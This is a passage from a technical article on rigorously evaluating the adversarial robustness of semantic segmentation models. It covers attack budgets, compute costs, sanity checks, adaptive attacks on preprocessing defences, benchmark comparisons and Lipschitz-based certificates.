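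8. Release the checkpoint and the attack code. Other groups can then attack the model with methods that did not exist when its authors tested it. Releasing the attacked images also lets anyone check the score with one forward pass per image. They need a format that keeps fractions of a grey level, because rounding can weaken a perturbation.

The benchmark's Euclidean tests show why the first step matters. Its supplement gives ε = 64 and a step size of 0.1 for 20 steps, without naming the colour scale. A sample configuration elsewhere writes 8/255 as "epsilon=8", which suggests that 64 means 64/255, or about 0.25. A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.25, spread evenly over a 512 by 512 image, changes each colour value by only 0.07 grey levels. If ε really is 64 on the 0–1 scale, 20 steps of 0.1 can move the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 2, or 0.6 grey levels per value when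 spread evenly. The benchmark describes models as slightly more robust to Euclidean attacks than to maximum-norm ones, but under either reading the Euclidean attack could change the image much less than the maximum-norm attack could.

### What the tests cost

Croce and colleagues' SEA ensemble runs three attacks of 300 iterations each. On the 500 Cityscapes validation images, this takes 500 × 3 × 300 = 450,000 forward-backward passes, while FGSM takes 500.

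The times in the table are rough estimates based on about 0.35 seconds per pass, the speed at which Rony and colleagues ran 500 iterations on each of these images with their largest model. Smaller models and newer hardware would be faster.

| Test | Passes per image | Passes for 500 images | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 500 | 3 minutes |
| PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, 20 steps each | 60 | 30,000 | 3 hours |
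| PGD100 | 100 | 50,000 | 5 hours |
| SEA | 900 | 450,000 | 43 hours |
| SEA at three budgets | 2,700 | 1,350,000 | 5 days |

Tuning the step size adds to the compute required. Trying five step sizes on 50 held-out images, with 300 iterations each, takes 75,000 passes for each combination of attack and perturbation budget.

Researchers can avoid most of this computation on weak models by running the fastest attacks first. If 20 steps of PGD reduce a model to 0.5% mIoU, a stronger attack can lower the score by at most another 0.5 points, so there is little reason to run one. If the model still scores 40% after the same attack, a stronger one might lower that score substantially, so the model needs the full ensemble.

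### Equal passes for competing attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks on image classifiers. It counts passes through the model and stops each attack after 2,000, forward and backward combined, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. Counting iterations would be less fair because some attacks use extra passes to restart several times or search for their own settings. *AttackBench* also keeps the best perturbation found during the run, whereas many attack programs return the last one.

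Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that the same attack could perform very differently across software libraries. They score an attack by how close it comes to the best result from the whole pool, with 100% as a perfect match. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a budget on the sum of all changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, so it used its passes on restarts and stopped before trying smaller perturbations.

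On ImageNet, under the maximum norm, the AdvLib version of APGD scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%. The original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib defaults to a loss based on logit differences. Reporting only "we used APGD" therefore omits the implementation and the loss, which can matter more than the choice between two attacks.

The score of Cinà and colleagues also avoids judging attacks at a single ε. They plot accuracy against ε and measure the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. Let A be the area for the attack and A* the area for the best result from the pool. Let R be the area under a flat line at the model's clean accuracy. The score is then

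(R − A) / (R − A*)

The same formula can summarise segmentation results. As an example, we can use the accuracies that Croce and colleagues measured on their robust VOC UPerNet at 0, 4, 8 and 12 grey levels, joining the points with straight lines and treating SEA as the best known attack. R is 1,112, and the areas are 883 for SEA, 928 for SegPGD and 966 for CosPGD, so SegPGD scores 80% and CosPGD 64%. These scores have the same limits as the original test, in which SEA had three times as many passes and a better optimiser. Adding a stronger attack to the pool would also lower the scores.

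No single attack reached 100% in the tests by Cinà and colleagues, which supports finishing with an ensemble of attacks. None of their top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. Both findings come from classifiers, but they agree with the results for segmentation.

### Checks that an attack works

A high score after an attack may come from a robust model or a faulty attack. The following checks help tell them apart.

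| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the clean image from the attacked one | No colour value changes by more than ε | Wrong colour scale or missing projection |
| Remove the limit on ε | The score falls close to zero | A broken attack or gradient masking |
| Raise ε in stages | The score never rises | A stalled attack or an unsuitable step size |
| Replace one step with many | The score does not rise | An unsuitable step size or misleading gradients near the clean image |
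| Add random noise of the same size | The noise does much less damage than the attack | A coding error or uninformative gradients |
| Apply perturbations from another model | They do less damage than the white-box attack | Gradient masking or too few steps |

Cinà and colleagues take the test with unlimited ε from Carlini and colleagues' 2019 paper, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Without a limit, an attacker can replace the image with any other, so a working attack should succeed every time. (They write that any success rate other than zero indicates a mistake, evidently meaning 100%.) Several implementations failed this test. For example, the Foolbox library's version of the BB attack succeeded on only about 38% of CIFAR-10 images under one of the norms.

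On VOC, a model that labels everything as background still has 74% pixel accuracy, so an attack that turns the image grey might leave the score there. With no limit on ε, the attacker could lower it further by painting a large sheep over the background. A score of 74% therefore still means that the attack failed to find a stronger perturbation.

Small violations of these rules can be harmless. Random starting points can raise a score by a fraction of a point, and the image with the highest loss may not have the fewest correct pixels.

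Readers can apply similar checks to published tables. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* lists an mIoU of 79.47% for the robust UPerNet under SegPGD with the APGD optimiser, although the model's clean mIoU is 75.20%. An attack should not raise mIoU by four points. The adjacent accuracy column shows 48.60%, so the two values were probably swapped.

### Defences that alter the input

Some defences blur, compress or denoise an image before the model labels it. An attack that computes gradients from the model alone optimises the perturbation for a different system from the one being tested. An adaptive attack optimises it for the defence and the model together.

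How the attack gets a gradient through the defence depends on the kind of processing:

- If the processing is differentiable, as with an autoencoder, the attack can compute the gradient through it in the usual way.
- If it includes rounding, as JPEG compression does, the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack can run the real compression on the way forward and compute the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged.
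- If it is random, the attack can average the gradient over several random draws at each step, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one of them.

In all three cases, ε limits the change to the image before the defence processes it, since that is the image an attacker controls. The test should score the output of the complete system.

By combining the last two methods, Arnab and colleagues removed most of the apparent protection that random JPEG compression gave DeepLab v2.

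Adaptive attacks can take a lot of compute. With 10 random draws per step, SEA would need 9,000 passes per image, or 4.5 million for the Cityscapes validation set. That would take 18 days at the speed assumed above, so testing on a sample of the images may be the only practical option.

Computing gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged can fail when the defence alters the image heavily. A separate network that imitates the defence might then give better gradients. Testing with perturbations computed on other models is a useful extra check.

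### Cheap fixed attacks in large benchmarks

The full procedure takes too much compute for a study of many models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* ran 2,052 evaluations on 76 segmentation models, covering both attacks and ordinary image corruptions such as fog and blur. It used PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD at 8/255, with α = 0.01 and 20 steps each, and measured each model's reliability by its lowest mIoU under the three attacks.

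Such a test takes less compute than SEA. On 500 images, testing 76 models would take 2.3 million passes with the three short attacks and 34 million with SEA. The test also uses the same attack settings for every model, with no tuning that might favour one of them. The benchmark paper cites earlier papers on CosPGD and optical flow to support the claim that 20 steps are enough to compare models. Others can reuse the benchmark's stored results instead of repeating the attacks.

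The argument relies on weak and strong attacks ranking models in the same order, which they don't always do. Some defended PSPNets change rank between 10 and 100 steps. In another example, from the benchmark's supplement, Mask2Former, a model that predicts a set of masks and a class for each, looked slightly more robust than the other models under 20 steps of PGD. In a test on ADE20K with 40 steps at 2/255, it scored 0.35% mIoU, while a SegFormer model scored 3.8%. The supplement concludes that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack". The two tests differ in both budget and number of steps, so it isn't clear which change reversed the order.

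The benchmark also tested Mask2Former with fewer attacks. It could not run SegPGD or CosPGD on the model because the model's code does not provide a loss for each pixel. Mask2Former's reliability score therefore comes from one attack, while the other models' scores are the lowest of three. An adapted attack should be possible because Mask2Former ultimately labels every pixel, but according to the benchmark, it would require substantial code changes.

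Even so, the main text cites Mask2Former as evidence that design matters more than size, because it appears more robust than InternImage despite having far fewer parameters. The supplement includes no retest of InternImage, so the comparison could still be right, but the SegFormer result makes it doubtful.

The short attacks do support the benchmark's broader finding, because they broke almost all of the models at 8/255 and no stronger attack could make those models look robust. Only the ranking of the remaining models, which keep some of their score, is uncertain. A large benchmark could therefore run the three short attacks on every model and SEA only on the remaining ones. If five of the 76 models remained, this would take about 4.5 million passes on 500 images, an eighth of the number needed to run SEA on all of them. The benchmark would also need smaller perturbation budgets, because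 at 8/255 there may be too few remaining models to compare.

### Certificates as lower bounds

An attack can only give an upper bound on a model's worst-case score. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the score cannot fall below a certain value for any perturbation within a stated budget. With both, one knows that

certified score ≤ true worst-case score ≤ score after the attack

as long as all three refer to the same model, images, norm and ε.

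Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, obtain certificates from Lipschitz networks. When the image changes by a Euclidean distance d, the logits of such a network, taken together, change by a Euclidean distance of at most L·d, where L is a known constant. They keep L small by constraining every layer of a DeepLabv3-like model.

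For a correctly labelled pixel, let m be the gap between its highest and second-highest logit. The cheapest way to change the label is to lower the highest logit by m/2 and raise the other by m/2, a change of length m/√2. The image must therefore change by at least

r = m / (√2 · L)

For a pixel that is already wrong, r = 0.

A perturbation that changes several pixels' labels must pay for all of them. Any set of pixels that it makes wrong must satisfy

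Σ rᵢ² ≤ ε²

Massena and colleagues sort the pixels by r and add up the squared values, starting from the smallest, until the next one would push the total above ε². The remaining pixels must stay correct. Suppose five pixels have r values of 0, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.20, and ε is 0.1. The squares of the first three add up to 0.0061, which is below the limit of 0.01, but adding the fourth brings the total to 0.0125. At most three pixels can be wrong, so the certified accuracy is 40%, compared with 80% on the clean image. Treating each pixel on its own would certify only the fifth, because the other four have r below 0.1.

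The table compares this method with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. SegCertify uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the image many times and certifies the labels that stay stable. Its guarantee holds with a chosen probability (99.9% in this test) and applies to the noisy voting procedure, not to the original network.

| ε (Euclidean norm) | Method | Certified accuracy | Forward passes | Time per image |
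|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.80% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.13% | 80 | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.34% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.84% | 120 | 63 s |

SegCertify gives the higher guarantee but takes about 600 times as long, so Massena and colleagues ran it on only 100 images, while the Lipschitz results cover the whole test set. They count a pixel as wrong if SegCertify returns no label for it.

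The certified budgets are very small. An image of this size has about 3.1 million colour values, so a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.1 can change all of them by only 0.014 grey levels. Changing every value by 8 grey levels gives a norm of 55.6, more than 500 times larger. The certificate therefore does not establish robustness at 8/255, but it covers concentrated changes, such as raising one colour value by 25 grey levels.

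Certified pixel accuracy can also be high even when the guarantees for small classes are weak. For the "person" class on Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues report an IoU of 47.37% on clean images. The certified IoU falls to 31.76% at ε = 0.01 and to 3.83% at ε = 0.1, where certified pixel accuracy is still 81.80%.

Certified models also lose clean performance. A Lipschitz network tuned for accuracy reached 51.80% mIoU on Cityscapes, compared with 64.55% for the same architecture without the constraint. This Lipschitz network was still too sensitive to give useful certificates, so Massena and colleagues trained the certified models with settings that give up more accuracy for stability.

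Massena and colleagues compared the guarantee with actual attack results by running three attacks on 500 images from a dataset of cats and dogs and keeping the most damaging result for each image. Accuracy under attack stayed above the certificate, as it must, and the gap grew with ε. Part of the gap arises because the certificate assumes that every change to the logits within the limit is possible, even though there may be no image that produces it. The rest may come from attacks that missed stronger perturbations. One of the three attacks, PDPGD, did little damage to robust models in the tests of Halmosi and colleagues, so a stronger set might lower the measured accuracy and narrow the gap.

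### Reading two published numbers

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* collects results from earlier papers on adversarially trained models. It lists an attacked mIoU of 23.04% for the DDC-AT PSPNet and 34.6% for the robust UPerNet of Croce and colleagues. These two figures aren't comparable, so the 11.6-point gap doesn't show that the UPerNet is more robust.

Both tests used a budget of 8/255. The table names no dataset, but its clean scores of 75.98% and 75.20% are close to the 76.0% and 75.9% that Croce and colleagues list for the two models on VOC. Both scores also appear to be pooled mIoU. The attacks were very different, though. The PSPNet faced 10 steps of CosPGD, while the UPerNet faced SEA, which takes 900 passes per image. (The table lists SEA with 100 iterations, but Croce and colleagues describe 300 for each of its three attacks.)

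The two numbers are upper bounds on worst-case mIoU, 23.04% for the PSPNet and 34.6% for the UPerNet, so either model could be more robust. The PSPNet's bound is likely much looser because its attack used one ninetieth of the computation.

When Croce and colleagues ran SEA on both models, the PSPNet scored 0.0% and the UPerNet 34.6%, so the UPerNet leads by 34.6 points instead of 11.6. The PSPNet's two scores, 23.04% and 0.0%, are upper bounds on the same quantity, so the lower one replaces the higher. Most of the difference between them probably comes from the number of steps. Croce and colleagues reduced the PSPNet to 3.2% with 300 steps of their version of CosPGD.

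The two models in the corrected comparison differ in architecture, backbone, training budget and training method, so the 34.6 points do not measure the benefit of any one of these.

### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to compare a score with others. The example entries describe the robust VOC UPerNet. The image-wise score comes from the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues, and the other results come from Croce and colleagues.

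| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and training | UPerNet with a robust ConvNeXt-T backbone; five attack steps at 4/255 |
| Images | VOC validation set; resized to 512 × 512, central 473 × 473 crop |
| Budget | Maximum norm; 4, 8 and 12 grey levels |
| Attacks | SEA: three losses, APGD with a shrinking budget, 300 iterations each |
| Passes per image | 900 at each budget |
| Tuning | Settings, number of values tried and images used |
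| Choice of worst result | Per image for accuracy; greedy search for pooled mIoU |
| Pixels counted | All labelled pixels, including background |
| Clean score | 92.7% accuracy, 75.9% mIoU |
| Attacked score at 8/255 | 71.7% accuracy, 34.6% pooled mIoU; 13.2% image-wise mIoU |
| Public files | Checkpoint, attack code with library version, attacked images |
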